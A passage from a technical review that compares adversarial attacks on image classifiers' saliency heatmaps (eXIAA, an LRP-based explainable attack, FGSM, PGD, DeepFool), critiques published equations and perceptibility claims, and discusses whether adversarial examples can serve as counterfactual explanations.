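Making the perturbation five times as strong only about doubled the heatmap change on both networks. The measure probably accounts for part of this, since summed absolute change levels off for any heatmap that keeps moving. It is less likely to explain the difference between attack and noise, because the same measure applies to both. On ViT-B16, this difference grew until α = 0.12 and then stopped, so strengthening the attack further added only about as much heatmap change as strengthening the noise would have. On ResNet-18, the difference never exceeded 3.2 points.

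On ResNet-18, noise changed the heatmap 94% as much as the attack did at α = 0.03 and 96% as much at α = 0.15. At all five blending weights, noise changed the heatmap more than the attack did when top-k was 0.01 or 0.05. Those top-k settings alter the fewest pixels, so the attack should be hardest to notice there. Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the baseline at equal α. That doesn't hold for this combination of network and heatmap method, but it does for gradient maps on the same network, where the attack beat noise even at a top-k of 0.01, by 24.9% to 22.2% at the lowest blending weight.

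On ViT-B16, the attack clearly changes the heatmap more than the noise baseline does. At α = 0.03, the attack changed it by 71.9%, about as much as the baseline did at α = 0.09. Pesce and colleagues describe the baseline only as Gaussian noise added to the original. Its effect grows with both α and top-k, so they evidently scaled it to the attack in some way, but the two perturbations may not be equally large.

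### Stronger or more widespread

An attacker can enlarge this perturbation by blending more strongly or by blending in more values, and the two aren't equivalent. On ResNet-18, α = 0.09 with a top-k of 0.1 changed the DeepLIFT SHAP map by 63.0%, while α = 0.03 with a top-k of 0.4 changed it by 59.9%. If the original image and the one blended into it differ about equally everywhere, the second setting gives a perturbation with a larger ℓ1 norm but an ℓ2 norm a third smaller, and its largest change to any pixel is about a third as big. The second setting also changed the network's confidence less, by 2.0 percentage points instead of 3.6.

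However, adding more values doesn't always increase the heatmap change. For gradient maps on ResNet-18 at α = 0.03, raising the top-k from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered the change from 63.5% to 62.2%. A search over all perturbations within a limit could have kept the smaller, more effective one. A one-step method like eXIAA computes a single perturbation from its settings, so the heatmap change isn't guaranteed to keep rising as the perturbation grows.

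The choice of the second picture also affects how far the heatmap moves. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, pictures from the second most likely class moved it at least as far as the average over all other classes. The content of the perturbation therefore has some effect beyond its size, even where noise moves the heatmap almost as far.

### What the larger perturbation costs

As α rose from 0.03 to 0.15 at a top-k of 0.1, the average change in ResNet-18's confidence rose from 1.1 to 6.5 percentage points, with each step adding slightly more than the one before. ViT-B16's rose from 1.1 to 6.1. Each step added less to the heatmap change, while the effect on the prediction kept growing. At an α of 0.03, ResNet-18's heatmap changed by about 35% for each point of change in confidence, compared with 12% at 0.15. In the most extreme setting, with a top-k of 0.8, the average change in confidence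 was almost 17 points. These averages don't show how many images kept their label, which an attack on an explanation requires.

Pesce and colleagues also plot SSIM between the original and corrupted images. They report high similarity throughout, with the attacked images slightly less similar to the originals than the noisy ones. For ResNet-18 and DeepLIFT SHAP, this further weakens the case for the attack, because noise changed the heatmaps nearly as much with less distortion by SSIM. Comparing the two at equal SSIM could well remove the attack's small lead.

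They chose the range of α so that the perturbation goes from unrecognisable to "quite visible", and note that visibility differs between pairs of pictures and between people. They didn't test visibility with viewers, so their claim that the final image looks the same to the human eye is based on SSIM and their own judgement. The claim can't apply to the whole range, since they describe the upper end as visible.

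Viewer tests on other attacks give some idea of how visibility trades off against heatmap change. In the timed test by Laidlaw and colleagues, the share of people who noticed the perturbation rose much faster from ε = 4 to 8 than from 2 to 4. If eXIAA is a guide, heatmap change slows down over that same range. The first, faintest part of the perturbation would then change the heatmap most for the visibility it adds, and each further increase would add more visibility and less heatmap change. This compares different attacks on different pictures, so it can only suggest the shape of the trade-off.

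Other recent experiments cover only parts of such a curve. In 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared original images with versions attacked at ε values of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, but they studied the confidence of the models' answers rather than heatmaps.

### The same budget on different networks

Pesce and colleagues conclude that ViT-B16 is more vulnerable than ResNet-18. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found the opposite order between a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. They searched within a fixed size limit for the perturbation that turns the gradient map furthest, with a penalty for changing the output:

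$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \left\| \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|} - \frac{h(x')}{\|h(x')\|} \right\| - \gamma\,\|l-l'\|$$

Here $l$ and $l'$ are the log-probabilities before and after the perturbation. Dividing each heatmap by its length leaves only its direction to compare, so two maps can differ by at most 2. Without special training, the ResNet-50 scored 0.61 and the transformer 0.11. If the penalty is negligible, those scores correspond to changes of about 36 and 6 degrees in the heatmap's direction.

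Several differences could explain the reversal. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on ImageNette and replaced the transformer's usual smooth units with ReLUs, while Pesce and colleagues used pretrained networks. One attack searches for the worst case and the other blends in a picture. The studies also measure heatmap change differently. If blending scales up all of a transformer's scores by the same factor, the summed absolute change increases but the direction of the map stays the same. Neither result supports a general ranking of transformers and convolutional networks.

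*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports similar results. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had an instability score of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. On Swin, a transformer that relates patches only within local windows, it was as stable as plain Grad-CAM. Another method, VarGrad, was stable on the convolutional network but had an instability score of 73.5 on Swin-B. Stability depends more on the combination of method and network than on either alone.

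Training also affects how much the heatmap changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a larger learning rate leads training to networks with less curvature, and therefore steadier gradient maps. With a suitable learning rate, the ResNet-50's heatmap-change score fell from 0.61 to 0.10 under the same limit on perturbation size, while its accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. A report of how far a budget of 8 moves the heatmap therefore needs to include the training recipe, as well as the network and the heatmap method.

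How much the heatmap changes also depends on the images. Babadi and Karimipour compared the top patches of CLIP's heatmaps before and after their label-keeping attack, using intersection over union (the area two sets share divided by the area they cover together). Across three versions of CLIP, the average overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. If both sets contain the same number of patches, an average of 0.87 means that roughly 93% of the top patches were the same after the attack. The heatmap in their airplane example, with an overlap of 0.225, changed far more than the average on any of the three datasets.

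### Attacks aimed at the label

FGSM and PGD don't take the heatmap into account, so any heatmap change they cause is a side effect. *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (Nur and Sadat, 2024) measured this side effect for FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and is essentially PGD without a random start. The tests used 189 ImageNet images and EfficientNetV2B0, a convolutional network. The perturbation budget was 2.5%, or about 6.4 on the 0–255 scale if the percentage refers to the full pixel range.

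For each picture, they took the 15% of pixels with the highest heatmap scores and measured their overlap with an outline of the object, again as intersection over union. All values are percentages.

| | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.94 | 58.73 | 45.50 |
| Grad-CAM overlap with the object | 34.66 | 33.67 | 32.75 |
| LIME overlap with the object | 24.78 | 24.57 | 24.63 |
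| SmoothGrad overlap with the object | 19.83 | 19.63 | 19.46 |

Accuracy fell by half, but the heatmap scores barely changed. The scores compare each heatmap with the object rather than with the original heatmap, so a steady score doesn't mean the heatmap stayed the same. Suppose a dog fills 30% of a picture and the heatmap's top 15% of pixels all lie on its front half. The overlap with the dog is 15/30, or 50%. If an attack moves all of those pixels to the back half, the overlap is still 50%, even though the two heatmaps share no top pixels.

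The averages also include many pictures on which the attack failed. The accuracies correspond to 170 correct pictures out of 189 without an attack, 111 under FGSM and 86 under BIM, so FGSM added a net 59 errors and BIM a net 84. Even if the whole drop in the Grad-CAM score came from those pictures, it would be only about 3 points per picture for FGSM and 4 for BIM, so including the failed attacks doesn't explain much of why the average drop is small.

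The heatmaps may have stayed on the object in most cases. Nur and Sadat kept only pictures with a single object that software could outline cleanly, and their classes are all animals. When an attack changes the prediction from one kind of bird to another, there is no obvious reason for the heatmap to move off the bird. Their data fit both a heatmap that stays still and one that moves within the animal. Comparing the heatmaps before and after the attack, with noise as a baseline, would distinguish the two. Nur and Sadat suggest that their metrics may not be sensitive enough to detect adversarial perturbations, which seems the safest reading.

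Label-changing attacks are likely to be inefficient at moving heatmaps. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the heatmap fastest and the one that changes the class score fastest, and described the two as orthogonal. Two random directions would usually be nearly orthogonal too, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and random directions in a space that large lie within about 2 degrees of a right angle 95% of the time. The result suggests that the two directions are unrelated, and that FGSM may do little more to a heatmap than random noise does. The airplane example by Babadi and Karimipour fits this, since FGSM and PGD moved the heatmap only slightly further than the attack designed to move it, despite having a far larger budget.

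*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps at a series of budgets for a network trained to resist perturbations and to learn new classes from a few examples. From ε = 0.05 to 0.15, accuracy fell but the highlighted region stayed roughly in place. At 0.20 the region began to shift in the pictures of a sail, a dome and a piano, and at 0.25 it shifted more clearly in all the pictures. If those budgets are on the 0–1 scale, the shift began at about 51 on the 0–255 scale. Almost everyone in the side-by-side test by Shah and colleagues found the difference annoying at 32 on that scale.

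For this network, the perturbation would therefore be obvious long before the heatmap moved. The SqueezeNet result was the reverse, since noise at a budget of 8 had already displaced most of the top pixels. The 2025 experiment favoured stability because it used coarse Grad-CAM maps and a robustly trained network, and relied on visual judgement of the shift, which ignores the small local changes that top-k overlap counts in full.

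## An attack built on heatmaps and its measured trade-off

FGSM and PGD change heatmaps only as a side effect of changing the label, while the explainable attack by Heidarizadeh and colleagues is designed to change both. They report an "explainability-perceptibility tradeoff", in which a larger perturbation increases explainability but is easier to see.

### The two-stage classifier

The eight categories in the first, coarse stage are fish, bird, reptile, clothes, food, vehicle, electrical device and dog. Each category has its own fine classifier, which picks a narrower class, such as "bunting" or "jay" for a bird. The fine classes cover 393 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. With VGG-16, the coarse stage is right 96% of the time and the fine classifiers are right 78% to 90% of the time.

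The coarse attack only has to change the category, while the fine attack has to change the finer class without changing the category.

### How relevance reaches the pixels

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, which now exists in several versions. Heidarizadeh and colleagues give the class to be explained a relevance of 1 and every other class 0, and then pass the relevance back with the z⁺ rule:

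$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit *i*, $w_{ij}^+$ is its weight into unit *j* if that weight is positive and zero otherwise, and $R_j$ is the relevance to be divided among unit *j*'s inputs. Suppose unit *j* has a relevance of 0.8 and three inputs, two that contribute 6 and 2 to its activation and a third with a negative weight. The first two receive 0.6 and 0.2, and the third receives nothing.

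Pixels need a different rule, called zᵝ, which takes account of their lowest and highest possible values, $l$ and $h$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k \left(x_k w_{kj} - l_k w_{kj}^+ - h_k w_{kj}^-\right)}\, R_j$$

On the 0–255 scale, a pixel with a value of 100 and a weight of 0.5 has a numerator of 50. With a weight of −0.2, the numerator is 31, also positive. A dark pixel with a negative weight counts as evidence for the class because brightening it would make the unit less active.

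Both rules come from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* by Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), who call a heatmap positive if it has no negative scores and conservative if its scores add up to the output it explains. In both formulas, the shares that a unit passes back are never negative and add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and a heatmap that starts from 1 adds up to 1.

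### The loss and the stopping rule

The attack starts with no perturbation. In each round it finds the class with the highest score and the runner-up, computes a heatmap for each, and changes the picture so as to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|R_{\mathrm{org}}^+\|_1 - \|R_{\mathrm{adv}}^+\|_1 - \|R_{\mathrm{org}}^-\|_1 + \|R_{\mathrm{adv}}^-\|_1$$

$R_{\mathrm{org}}$ is the perturbed picture's heatmap for the original class, $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is its heatmap for the runner-up class, and the signs mark the positive and negative scores in each. The aim is to weaken the evidence for the original class and strengthen the evidence for the runner-up.

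After each step, the algorithm clips the perturbation to within ε and the pixel values to the range 0–255. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, but this attack also uses the gradient's magnitude, so pixels with a larger effect on the loss change more. The attack stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image. The runner-up class can change between steps.

The published stopping rule compares the label with the correct answer, not with the classifier's original answer, so a picture that the classifier already gets wrong would count as a success after one step. At the stated accuracies, this could apply to about 4% of pictures in the coarse attack and perhaps 10% to 22% in the fine attack, unless Heidarizadeh and colleagues removed such pictures beforehand, which they don't mention doing.

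### From "vehicle" to "clothes"

In the photo of a car with a person inside, "clothes" is the second-ranked class after "vehicle". Heidarizadeh and colleagues show heatmaps for both classes before and after the attack, with ε at 10, 20 and 40. Relevance moves from the car to the person. As ε grows, the important regions stand out more and the rest of the picture fades, which is what they mean by better explainability.

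The paper also shows that its attack's perturbation is concentrated on the important regions, while the perturbation from DeepFool, an attack that looks for a change with a very small ℓ2 norm, is scattered. In an example of the fine attack, the classification of a bird changes from indigo bunting to jay. The relevance moves from the bird's eye and body to its beak and tail feathers, which the paper describes as typical of jays.

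The story about the car is plausible, since people usually wear clothes. But the published equations don't explain why the attack would produce it.

### What the loss adds up to

If we add up the positive scores in a heatmap and subtract the sizes of the negative ones, we get the plain sum of all the scores. The four terms of the loss therefore reduce to two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i R_{\mathrm{org},i} - \sum_i R_{\mathrm{adv},i}$$

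So the loss depends only on the totals of the two heatmaps, not on where the relevance lies. Montavon and colleagues point out that a map can be positive and conservative even if it gives every pixel the same score or puts the whole score on the first pixel. Replacing the LRP maps with either kind would leave the loss unchanged.

The LRP rules also preserve total relevance, so with a starting relevance of 1, both maps add up to 1 and the loss is 1 − 1 = 0 for every picture. (This fails if a unit has relevance to pass back but no positive input, which should be rare.) A constant loss has zero gradient, so the perturbation would stay at zero and the attack would never change a label.

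In the experiments, however, it changed at least 87% of them. The code must therefore differ from the equations somewhere, and the starting value is the likeliest place. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, start the z⁺ rule from the class's score instead of 1. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, also describes the relevance in each layer as adding up to the class score. With that start, the loss becomes

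$$\mathcal{L} = S_{\mathrm{org}}(x+\delta) - S_{\mathrm{adv}}(x+\delta)$$

This is the ordinary margin between the two class scores, which attacks have minimised for years without using heatmaps. Computing the heatmaps would then take time without changing the perturbation.

The figures fit this reading better than the printed one. Heidarizadeh and colleagues give an LRP norm for each heatmap and treat the relation between relevance and perceptibility as quantitative evidence for the trade-off. This makes sense only if the norms vary, but with a starting relevance of 1 they would all be 1.

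A different norm would also change the loss. Under the ℓ2 norm, a total relevance of 1 has a size of 1 on a single pixel but only 0.5 when spread evenly over four. An ℓ2 version would therefore spread out the relevance for the original class and concentrate the relevance for the runner-up. The paper's formula allows an ℓ2 norm, but the text specifies ℓ1. The paper has no link to code to check, and the abstract was unchanged when Heidarizadeh and colleagues presented the work later in 2025 at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. I therefore deduce from the equations and the results that the attack minimises the ordinary margin, but I can't rule out some other departure from the printed method.

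### Two classes, almost the same map

Sixt and colleagues found a further problem with the z⁺ rule, which multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix at each layer. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix that turns every input into the same pattern, differing only in brightness. The class being explained enters at the last layer, so its influence on the heatmap fades as the relevance moves back to the pixels.

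On VGG-16, the same type of network, the rule produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from a picture containing a cat and a dog. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more favourable to this family of methods. It argues that their maps reliably show which parts of a picture would matter if covered, but agrees that the maps barely change when the network's parameters are randomised.

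If this held for the coarse classifier, the "vehicle" and "clothes" maps would highlight the same regions, and the attack could hardly pick out the car in one and the person in the other. The coarse classifier has only eight outputs and was trained separately, so it may behave differently. Comparing the two maps on many unattacked pictures would show whether they differ enough to support the explanation.

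### Other attacks on relevance

Wang, Huang and colleagues had already attacked LRP maps to change labels in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generated by Attacking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2020). They built a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to many different pictures. In a 2022 chapter, *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generated by Using Attention Information*, they call their approach the first of its kind and report higher fooling ratios than traditional universal attacks on ImageNet, with better transfer to other networks. Heidarizadeh and colleagues instead compute a new perturbation for each picture, which suits their purpose better because a universal pattern can't show which features of a particular picture led to the decision.

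Two members of that team also worked on an attack whose loss looks much like the 2025 one. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020), Chen, He and colleagues tried several losses based on heatmaps. One, the boundary loss, is the ℓ1 norm of the correct class's heatmap minus the ℓ1 norm of the runner-up's. They computed the heatmaps with softmax-gradient LRP, whose starting values depend on the network's probabilities, so the heatmaps' norms can vary.

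They then made attacked pictures with ResNet-50 and tested how many also fooled other networks. With every loss, almost all the pictures fooled ResNet-50 itself, but those made with the boundary loss fooled each of the seven other networks least often. On DenseNet-121, the boundary loss succeeded 50.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for PGD. Taking the logarithm of each norm before subtracting raised the boundary loss's rate to 74.9%. Another of their losses rescales each map by its maximum and rewards any difference from the original map. Unlike the 2025 loss, it depends on where the relevance lies, and its success rate on DenseNet-121 was 67.1%.

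Other explainable attacks from 2025 restrict the perturbation instead of working on the heatmap. *GSE* (Sadiku et al., 2025) confines it to groups of pixels in meaningful areas of the image. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin et al., 2025) changes very few pixels and distinguishes "obscuring noise" from "leading noise". Both are meant to let people learn something from the perturbation itself.

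### Perceptibility in numbers

Heidarizadeh and colleagues measure perceptibility as the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the picture, averaged over all pictures in the test set $D$:

$$\rho_p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\|\delta\|_p}{\|x\|_p}$$

Raising every pixel of a uniform grey patch from 100 to 104 gives a ρ of 0.04 under all three norms. The same increase of 4 on a patch with the value 50 gives 0.08, so ρ is higher for the same change to a darker picture.

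They tested the coarse attack on 1,000 pictures, and adapted DeepFool and PGD to the two-stage classifier for comparison:

| Coarse attack | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | ρ∞ | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε = 10 | 0.0216 | 0.0294 | 0.0399 | 87.1% |
| LRP, ε = 20 | 0.0174 | 0.0323 | 0.0778 | 92.5% |
| LRP, ε = 40 | 0.0195 | 0.0405 | 0.1557 | 99.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.0031 | 0.0045 | 0.0408 | 100% |
| PGD | 0.0224 | 0.0262 | 0.0101 | 100% |

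The fine attack needed smaller perturbations:

| Fine attack | ρ₁ | ρ₂ | ρ∞ | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε = 10 | 0.0084 | 0.0127 | 0.0241 | 98.7% |
| LRP, ε = 20 | 0.0079 | 0.0145 | 0.0542 | 100% |
| LRP, ε = 40 | 0.0066 | 0.0151 | 0.0819 | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.0013 | 0.0020 | 0.0029 | 100% |
| PGD | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.0035 | 95.7% |

Whether a larger budget makes the coarse attack more perceptible depends on the norm. From ε = 10 to ε = 40, ρ∞ almost quadruples and ρ₂ rises by 38%, but ρ₁ falls by 10%. In the fine attack, ρ₁ falls at every step and ends up 21% lower, so by that norm a larger budget gives a smaller perturbation and there is no trade-off.

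The rise in ρ∞ adds little information because it mostly reflects the chosen limit ε. The brightest value in a photo is usually close to 255, and dividing the limits of 10, 20 and 40 by 255 gives 0.039, 0.078 and 0.157. The coarse attack's results match these almost exactly, so nearly every picture must have had at least one pixel value changed by the full ε. In the fine attack at ε = 40, the largest change averaged only about 21, because the label often changed before any pixel reached the limit.

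### How a larger budget can give a smaller total

The stopping rule and the uneven steps can together produce this pattern. In an invented example, the original class leads by a margin of 260 points. One strong pixel lowers the margin by 20 points for each level it changes, and each of 20 weak pixels lowers it by 1 point per level. Each step moves a pixel by twice its per-level effect, so the strong pixel moves 40 levels and each weak pixel moves 2. The attack stops once the margin is gone.

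| ε | Steps | Strong pixel | Each weak pixel | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 90 | 20.5 | 10 | −20 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 60 | 21.9 | 20 | −180 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 80 | 41.0 | 40 | −580 |

At ε = 10, the strong pixel reaches its limit too early, and the attack needs another step, in which all the weak pixels move again. One step is enough at ε = 20 and ε = 40, but at ε = 40 the strong pixel moves further than necessary. As ε increases, the ℓ1 norm falls and then partly recovers, while the other two norms rise, as in the coarse results. The example only shows that the mechanism can work, since the paper gives neither the step size nor the maximum number of steps.

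The tables give some support for this. Dividing ρ₁ by ρ₂ roughly measures how evenly an attack spreads its perturbation. PGD's fine attack has a ratio of 1.18, about what an equal change to every pixel would give on a typical photo. As the budget ε rises from 10 to 40, the LRP attack's ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.48 in the coarse version and from 0.66 to 0.44 in the fine version, so its perturbation becomes more concentrated. DeepFool's coarse attack has a ratio of 0.69, which makes its perturbation about as uneven as the LRP attack's at ε = 10. If DeepFool's looks more scattered, the difference must be in where the large changes are, which none of these norms measure.

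Failed attacks, which run for the maximum number of steps, may also have raised ρ₁ at small budgets. They made up 12.9% of the coarse attacks at ε = 10, compared with 0.7% at ε = 40. They can't be the whole explanation, because ρ₁ also fell between ε = 20 and ε = 40 in the fine attack, where every attack succeeded.

Part of the improvement in explainability that Heidarizadeh and colleagues saw with larger ε could come from the step size. If the heatmaps start from class scores, the final margin, shown in the last column of the example, equals the difference between the totals of the two maps. A larger ε then gives more contrast between the maps because the last step overshoots by more. With very small steps, the attack would stop with the margin just past zero at every budget, and the totals would be nearly equal.

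### Comparison with PGD and DeepFool

Heidarizadeh and colleagues write that their coarse attack has perceptibility comparable to PGD's in both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The table shows that the two are roughly comparable in ℓ1 and ℓ2, at least at ε = 10, but not in ℓ∞. The LRP attack's ℓ∞ value is 0.0399 at its lowest budget, compared with 0.0101 for PGD, and the gap is about fifteenfold at ε = 40. Their other claim, that the attack matches DeepFool in ℓ∞ at ε = 10, is correct.

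DeepFool changed every label with a perturbation six to nine times smaller in ℓ2 norm than the LRP attack's. The paper therefore compares heatmaps from perturbations of very different sizes, and a perturbation that much larger would probably change a heatmap more, however it was made.

They also say that their method allows a larger perturbation that is still imperceptible, but they didn't test this with viewers. In viewer tests of other attacks, most people could find perturbations with a budget of only 8 when they looked for them. The comparison is loose because those perturbations could cover the whole picture, but a change of up to 40 concentrated on a car and its driver needs a viewer test before anyone calls it imperceptible.

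### Why a new label must change at least one of two heatmaps

A label-changing attack can't leave both heatmaps alone if each map adds up to its class's score. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved this for a measure that compares the maps for the original class $y$ and the new class $y'$:

$$\tfrac12\Big(\|h_y(x)-h_y(x')\|_1 + \|h_{y'}(x)-h_{y'}(x')\|_1\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(S_y(x)-S_{y'}(x)\big)$$

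Suppose an attack changes the score for "vehicle" from 8 to 5 and the score for "clothes" from 3 to 6. The total of the "vehicle" map must fall by 3 and that of the "clothes" map must rise by 3, so the pixel scores in each map must change by at least 3 in total. The left side is then at least 3, above the limit of 2.5. The limit depends only on the original scores, so it holds for a perturbation of any size.

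The limit is also fairly tight in practice. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the median measured change was 4.36 and the median limit was 3.54. Boopathy and colleagues built attacks that change the label while trying to keep the heatmaps from changing. Raising the attack budget by 60% changed the two-class measure by only about 2% on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, so the larger budget did little to make hiding easier. The measure for the original class alone changed by about 6%. An attack can keep the original class's heatmap fairly steady while the new class's heatmap changes even more than it does under PGD.

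Defenders can also use this result. Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to keep their heatmaps steady under perturbation, then attacked them with PGD at a budget of 8/255. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 6% of images correctly and an adversarially trained one 17%. Networks trained to keep the maps for both the original and competing classes steady reached 27% to 29%. Keeping only the original class's map steady gave 6.5%.

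The theorem supports the explainable attack's basic idea that a changed label should leave a trace in the heatmaps, but it applies to every attack that changes the label, including ones that ignore heatmaps. In one of Boopathy and colleagues' examples, PGD turned a monkey into a fish, and the "monkey" map weakened while the "fish" map grew stronger, much like the "vehicle" and "clothes" maps. This pattern is therefore not evidence that the LRP attack explains more than PGD does.

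The theorem also doesn't specify where the change occurs. In the example with scores of 8 and 3, every pixel of the "vehicle" map could lose three eighths of its score and every pixel of the "clothes" map could double. The label would change and the theorem would hold, but no relevance would have moved from the car to the person. If the heatmaps start from 1, as in the printed equations, their totals never change and the theorem gives no guarantee.

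### The evidence for better explanations

The claim that explainability improves with ε rests on the example pictures, because the 1,000-picture test covers only fooling ratios and perturbation sizes. Heidarizadeh and colleagues don't report how much relevance moved on average, or how far random noise of the same size would have moved it. They also didn't ask people whether the maps at ε = 40 helped them understand the classifier better than those at ε = 10.

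They anticipate part of this criticism by writing that their approach "prioritizes explainability" and does not claim better fooling ratios or perceptibility. That is a fair answer to the objection that DeepFool succeeds more often with smaller perturbations, but it doesn't help with the comparison of explanations. That comparison would require enlarging the DeepFool and PGD perturbations to the same ℓ2 size as the LRP attack's, on the same pictures, and measuring the share of relevance on the car and on the person each time.

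## Whether a perturbation can explain a model without being seen

If explainability and visibility trade off, as Heidarizadeh and colleagues report, the designer of an attack can still settle for some of each. A stronger argument would rule out any compromise:

1. A perturbation explains a decision to a person only if the person can see what changed.
2. People can't see an imperceptible perturbation.
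3. So an imperceptible perturbation can't explain a decision.

The conclusion follows only if people see only the attacked picture. "Imperceptible" means that they don't notice the change in that picture, but an explanation can include more than that picture. Anyone who also has the original can subtract one picture from the other and magnify the difference. With a budget of 8, multiplying the difference by 15 and adding it to mid-grey gives values from 8 to 248, nearly the full range from black to white.

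*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives an example that shows where the argument goes wrong. A bank's software would refuse a woman a loan, so she claims to have two more pets than she has and gets the loan. The bank sees only the form she submitted and has no reason to check how many pets she has. She knows both versions of the form, so the same change that deceives the bank explains the software to her by showing that it takes pets into account.

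The argument would hold for a single person who sees only the altered image, such as a doctor looking at a manipulated scan. But showing someone only the altered image is a poor way to explain a classifier.

### Seeing, locating and understanding a change

Magnifying a perturbation makes it visible, but it still looks like noise. A person can see that a picture has changed, and where, without understanding why the change affected the label.

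Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that visibility is not enough to make a perturbation an explanation, whether or not it is necessary. Their example is the one-pixel attack by Jiawei Su and colleagues, which often changes a label by altering a single pixel. People can see that pixel and locate it exactly, but knowing that the classifier calls a picture "building" because of how red one pixel is doesn't help anyone understand the decision.

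Magnifying a perturbation doesn't always locate the change either. FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so a heatmap of how much each pixel changed would be equally bright nearly everywhere.

A magnified view of a perturbation can also draw attention to the wrong parts, because the strongest changes stand out most but may not be enough to change the label by themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, tested perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change with a small ℓ2 norm. They deleted the weakest changes until each perturbation altered only as many pixels as their own attack did. Only 6.7% of the pictures still fooled the classifier.

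### Counterfactual explanations

Some explanations consist of a change that people are meant to notice. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. Such an explanation states what would have to differ for the decision to change, for example: "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000. With £45,000, you would have been offered one."

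The search for a counterfactual is the same as the search for an adversarial example. Both minimise

$$d(x,x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'),\,y_{\mathrm{des}}\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the old input and the new one, $d'$ is the distance between the model's output and the desired output, and λ sets the balance. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial example is a counterfactual under another name. They thought that adversarial examples fail as explanations because they use unsuitable distances, which spread small changes over many variables, and because they describe pictures that could not occur in reality.

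Browne and Swift reject both reasons. The one-pixel attack changes a single variable and still explains nothing, and adversarial pictures can fool a classifier even after being printed and photographed. They argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. A loan applicant understands income, but nobody uses the redness of a pixel to recognise buildings. A counterfactual for a picture would need to refer to something like hubcaps. In their invented example, the label would have been "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Few units have such a clear meaning, though, and earlier researchers found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

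Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples differently. A counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different label, whether or not the new label is correct. An adversarial example only has to be within some distance ε of the original input, but its label must be wrong. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For a given 3, there would still be a closest picture that it calls a 9, and that picture really would show a 9.

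Neither definition refers to visibility. Freiesleben describes the contrast between counterfactual explanations, which point out a change, and attacks, which hide it, as "a difference in presentation and not in definition". The same perturbed picture can serve as an explanation or an attack, depending on what else people see. On this account, the two purposes need not conflict.

Freiesleben also objects to Browne and Swift's view that meaningful inputs separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Some researchers have developed attacks on tables of meaningful data that change only features experts consider irrelevant, and others have produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images. These cases show that meaningful inputs don't mark the boundary between the definitions, but they don't refute the point about explanation, because Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual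 explanation to be understandable to people.

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, by Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. These results are compatible with Freiesleben's distinction, since two methods can return the same input even if only the definition of an adversarial example requires the label to be wrong.

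A counterfactual should be the closest input that changes the model's output, which is a reason not to make perturbations larger for the sake of explanation. Suppose a bank's model ignores gender and would approve a woman's loan if her income were higher. If the bank shows her only a more distant counterfactual, in which she has a higher income and is also male, she will think that her gender played a part. The explainable attack by Heidarizadeh and colleagues has this weakness. DeepFool changed the same classifier's labels with a much smaller ℓ2 norm, so some of the explainable attack's perturbation may have been unnecessary, and a larger ε allows more unnecessary change.

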